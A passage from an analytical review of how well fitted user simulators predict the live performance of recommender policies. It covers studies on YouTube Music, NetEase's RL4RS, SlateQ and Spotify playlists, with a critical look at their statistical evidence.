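| Simulation | 200,000 simulated | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 people | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came within 0.2 points of the launch result for selections and within 0.3 points for artists shown. The live experiment missed by 1.9 and 0.5 points, respectively. However, the new policy changed both measures so little that a forecast of no change would have missed by only 1.2 and 0.8 points. The launch data don't establish that selections rose, because the interval includes zero. The evidence for a fall in artists shown is stronger, because the intervals from the simulation and the launch both exclude zero.

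The simulation's intervals are narrower than the live experiment's, but they cover the random variation from sampling 200,000 simulated users, not errors in the fitted networks. Simulating more users would not change this. Hsu and colleagues make the same distinction and say that uncertainty about the model needs separate methods.

The launch figures also have a weakness, because comparing people before and after the launch means assuming that nothing else changed their behaviour in the meantime.

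### Counterfactual robustness

A user model is counterfactually robust if it stays accurate under policies unlike those that produced its data. Testing this means keeping the user model fixed and changing the policy, which is the reverse of testing a recommender on changed users.

A user model can learn misleading patterns from logs because the old policy chose what each person saw. Suppose that policy showed a second jazz artist only to people who had selected the first. Nearly everyone in the logs who saw two jazz artists liked jazz, so a model could learn that people usually select the second one. If a new policy shows two jazz artists to everybody, the model will predict far too many selections. The session network is less likely to make this mistake because it receives each person's tastes as an input.

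The model passed the one test of this kind that Hsu and colleagues describe in detail. Its score for predicting selections was 0.760 on logs from after the launch, compared with 0.763 on its training data. They expect a model to pass when the training data are varied and the new policy isn't radically different from the old ones, and they say both conditions held here. The paper is inconsistent about how many policies produced the training data, mentioning several in one passage but only the previous policy in its account of this test.

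Nobody can directly check whether the predictions for a new policy are right before a live experiment. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest using the distance between the new policy and the policies that produced the data as a proxy. The smaller the distance, the more a developer should trust the simulation.

Hsu and colleagues say developers should measure this distance in the model's internal summaries of sessions. Suppose a new policy replaces every artist with a very similar one. Its lists have no artist in common with the old lists, but the internal summaries are nearly the same, so the predictions should be about as good as before. They warn that the distance may be difficult to estimate, and they don't test the proxy.

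They also suggest checking whether the summaries leave out anything important. If two different sessions produce the same summary, people should behave similarly afterward in both. If they don't, the model has lost information it needs for its predictions. Neither check would show that people had changed since the researchers collected the data.

### A larger change of policy

*RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides data for a harder test. The data come from an online NetEase game in which players buy items. Each page shows nine items in three rows, and the next row unlocks only when the player has bought everything in the current one.

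The logs include sessions from before and after NetEase introduced recommenders trained with reinforcement learning. In the version of the data with up to four pages per session, purchases rose from 8.83 to 10.84 per session, or 23%. By comparison, the new YouTube Music policy changed selections by about 1%.

Wang and colleagues fitted a simulator to the earlier logs and used it to predict rewards in the later ones. Its average error was 23.3 per session, or 13% of the average reward. The average reward changed by 31.2 between the two periods, so the error was three quarters as large as the change a developer would want to predict. A simulator fitted to both periods had an average error of 6.8 on the later logs, but it had been trained on them.

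This result is tentative. Wang and colleagues describe these experiments as ongoing, and in a similar experiment the average error had a standard deviation of about 13 across runs. The players may also have changed between the two periods. Still, the result fits the idea that a fitted simulator becomes less reliable as the new policy differs more from the old one.

The problem almost disappeared in the other direction, where a simulator fitted to the later logs had an average error of only 2.4 on the earlier ones. Perhaps the later recommenders produced more varied data, since they mixed items that players wanted with other items. The restaurant dialogues had a similar asymmetry.

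### Accurate purchases, inaccurate rewards

Wang and colleagues also found that a simulator can predict individual purchases well and rewards poorly. They fitted several neural networks to the single-page version of the data. One of the best, DIEN, gave an item the player bought a higher predicted probability than one the player didn't buy about 91% of the time, and it correctly predicted whether the player bought an item 83% of the time. But it got all nine items on a page right only 43% of the time, and its prediction of the total reward was off by 36.2 on average, when the average reward was 91.7.

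Errors about single items add up over a page. A measure that counts every item equally can't show whether those errors are on the more valuable items.

Part of the error would remain even with a perfect simulator. If a player buys an item worth 100 on half of their visits, the best prediction of the reward is 50, which is off by 50 on every visit but right on average. DIEN's overestimates and underestimates also nearly cancelled, leaving an average error of 0.5. This average matters more for comparing policies than the error in a typical session.

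The cancellation applies only to the pages in the test data, though. A policy trained on the simulator will tend to favour pages whose reward the simulator overestimates, because those appear to have the highest reward. Its predicted return can then be much too high, even if the simulator was accurate on average for the old policy. A developer should therefore check the trained policy's predicted return against real users.

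### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

Wang and colleagues did make such a check. They trained policies on their simulator with DQN, PPO and A2C, then ran them in the game for a month alongside the existing greedy recommender. The table gives the average simulated reward and the value of live sales relative to the greedy recommender's.

| Policy | Simulated reward | Live sales (greedy = 1) |
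|---|---|---|
| PPO | 319.7 | 1.239 |
| A2C | 282.1 | 1.190 |
| DQN | 226.1 | 1.143 |

Wang and colleagues report that the four policies ranked in the same order in the live test as in simulation, with the greedy recommender last in both. The chance of this match happening by luck is 1 in 24. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for the live results, but PPO led on every day of the test.

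The simulator exaggerated the differences between recommenders. PPO's lead over DQN was 41% in simulation and 8% in the game, although simulated reward and live sales aren't exactly the same measure. The simulated result would have badly misled a developer deciding whether PPO was worth extra cost. The ranking also depends on the goal. The greedy recommender had the highest conversion rate, followed by DQN, PPO and A2C.

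Wang and colleagues also used logs to estimate how well the policies would do. They used doubly robust methods, which combine inverse propensity scoring with a model's predictions. On the single-page data, the basic version ranked DQN first, PPO second and A2C last, which matched the live order less closely than the simulator's ranking did. But the live test used sessions with several pages, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

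The policies were retrained on the simulator every week during the live test, so the test compared three training methods as much as three fixed policies.

Hsu and colleagues compared policies that were much more alike. Their new onboarding policy scored each artist by how likely the user was to select that artist, plus a weight times how much the artist added to the coverage of different kinds of music. YouTube Music used a weight of 0.1. They simulated nine other weights and then tested three of them live. The table gives the change in selections, with 95% margins.

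| Weight on coverage | Simulation | Live, whole period | Live, each third of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% ± 3.42 | −0.12% ± 1.88 | +0.71%, +1.62%, −2.11% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% ± 3.16 | +0.75% ± 1.22 | +1.60%, +0.54%, +0.07% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% ± 3.32 | +0.79% ± 1.98 | +1.17%, +0.52%, +0.61% |

The simulation ranked the three weights in the same order as the full live test. Each third of the live test gave a different order, and only the last third matched the full test. Hsu and colleagues take this as imperfect evidence that a large simulation can rank policies better than a small live experiment.

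The evidence is weaker than it looks. Three policies would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the two best weights differed by only 0.04 points in the live test, far less than the margins of error. The simulated gain of 2.35% for a weight of 0.2 is also weak evidence. With nine settings and margins this wide, the best one would show a gain of roughly 2% on average even if every setting were only as good as the one already in use.

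For the number of artists shown, the simulation got the order wrong. It ranked the weight of 0.001 highest, with an increase of 0.75%. In the live test this weight tied for lowest, with a fall of 0.29%, and 0.2 was highest. (The order printed in the paper puts 0.2 last, which contradicts the paper's own figures.)

In another comparison, they simulated three models for predicting selections and chose the best. Its simulated gain in the rate of selections was 1.15% (interval −1.71% to 4.01%), and its gain in a live experiment was 2.06% (interval 0.20% to 3.92%). The choice was useful, but only the chosen model was tested live, so nobody knows whether the simulation ranked the three correctly.

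Hsu and colleagues point out that running live tests only on policies that look good in simulation hides some of a simulator's mistakes. A live test will reveal that the simulator overrated a policy, but developers drop the policies it underrates and never find out. They therefore recommend also testing some policies that look poor in simulation. They partly did this themselves by running a live test of the weight of 0.001, which had looked no better than the existing policy in simulation.

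### SlateQ on YouTube

After their simulations, SlateQ's developers ran a three-week trial on YouTube. A small share of users got recommendations from SlateQ, while the rest kept the existing recommender, which maximised immediate engagement. Both systems used the same input features and network structure, so SlateQ's advantage didn't come from extra information about users.

SlateQ's users had sessions with more engagement time, and the difference was statistically significant throughout the trial. This version used a crude choice formula that divided each item's predicted chance of a click by the sum over the slate, which leaves out the possibility of clicking nothing. Real people surely don't choose in exactly that way, so planning ahead can increase engagement even when the choice model is somewhat wrong. We can't tell from the trial how wrong the model was or how much more a better one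 would have increased engagement.

It also doesn't show whether a policy transfers from simulated users to people, because this policy was trained on logs of real visits to YouTube, not on simulated users. The developers describe a system that retrains periodically on new logs, so the policy probably wasn't frozen.

The developers tested only one variant live, SARSA with top-k serving. The trial therefore can't show whether SARSA is more robust than Q-learning, as they had suggested after their simulations. It also can't show whether optimal serving loses its advantage with real users, as it did with simulated users who paid less attention to items lower on the slate.

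The top three positions accounted for about 95% of engagement. People's attention may fall quickly down the slate, but SlateQ also put the items with the highest scores first, which could produce the same pattern. Showing some slates in random order would separate the two explanations.

### Testing simulated rewards on recorded choices

Some newer simulators haven't been tested on live users yet. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on logs from a Chinese short-video platform to predict whether a person with a given history will like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on a new video. It was right 70.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% before this training.

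Li and colleagues then had it predict the star ratings in English reviews of books, films and local businesses. It predicted the exact rating only 29% to 34% of the time, but that was 3 to 4 percentage points better than the best alternative they tried. For films, the correlation between its predictions and the real ratings was 0.70, so it was much better at telling which items people would prefer than at predicting their exact ratings.

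They froze this simulator and used its predicted ratings as rewards to train a smaller language model to recommend items. They tested the recommender on multiple-choice questions about which item a real person had preferred. It chose correctly 41.9% of the time for books, 42.8% for films and 38.0% for local businesses. A recommender of the same size that learned by imitating the simulator's written reasoning scored 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower.

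These questions check the recommender against real preferences, which a purely simulated test can't do. But the people had made their choices before the recommender existed, so the test can't show how they would respond to its recommendations. Li and colleagues also ran sessions of ten recommendations, in which their recommender earned the highest reward. That reward is a matched return, because the users in those sessions came from the same simulator that had supplied the training rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure people's long-term satisfaction.

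### A frozen policy with real listeners

Spotify trained a policy on one user model, then tested it on another and finally on real people. The policy, described in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023), chooses and orders tracks for a playlist. A listener picks a type of music, such as indie pop, and the policy selects from a pool of matching tracks. Its reward is the number of tracks the listener is likely to finish.

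The researchers fitted two models of listeners. The simple model predicts whether someone will finish a track from the track and the listener alone, so the order of tracks doesn't affect its predictions. The sequential model also uses the earlier tracks and how the listener responded to them. The researchers trained both models on sessions in which they had shuffled the tracks at random. Shuffling separates the effect of a track's position from an earlier recommender's prediction of how much people would like it, which should help with counterfactual robustness. But it provides no information about how people would respond to tracks that weren't in those sessions.

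Tomasi and colleagues trained the policy on the simple model because training on the sequential model was far more difficult. They then evaluated it on the sequential model, which tested a frozen policy under a changed choice model. On public data, where the task was to order 15 tracks, the trained policy averaged a return of 1.94, compared with 0.98 for random order.

Sorting the tracks by the simple model's predictions scored 2.46. This is the best possible policy for the simple listeners, so the trained policy's lower score is probably due mostly to imperfect training. The avoidable loss is unknown because there is no result on these data for a policy trained on the sequential listeners.

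They then fixed the policy and ran it on Spotify for a week. The test covered 2 million people and compared five ways of making playlists:

- Spotify's existing system
- random order
- sorting by how similar a track's description is to the listener's
- sorting by the simple model's predictions
- the trained policy

Tomasi and colleagues report a strong correlation between simulated and live performance for the last four policies. Random order did badly in both settings, sorting by similarity did better, and the other two did best. This is an easy test of ranking, since almost any simulator would put random order last. The two best policies were nearly equal in simulation and statistically indistinguishable live, so the test doesn't show that the simulator can distinguish between good policies.

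To calculate the simulated score, the researchers statistically separated listeners who finish most tracks from those who skip most of them, then combined the two groups' results and rescaled them. This is a reasonable way to handle such different groups. But a correlation based on four policies can depend heavily on choices like these, and it would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed them before seeing the live results.

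Compared with Spotify's existing system, the trained policy increased the number of tracks finished per session by 10.2%, with an interval from −26.8% to 47.1%. Tomasi and colleagues count the lack of a significant difference as a success, because they wanted to match the existing system. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes both a drop of about a quarter and a rise of almost half.

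They also trained a policy on the sequential model. Based on its score in simulation, they expected it to do better with real listeners than both the policy trained on the simple model and sorting by predictions. They estimated its live performance by extending the trend from the other four policies and didn't report running it live. Testing it on Spotify alongside the policy trained on the simple model would show how much of the loss between the two simulated groups also occurs with people.
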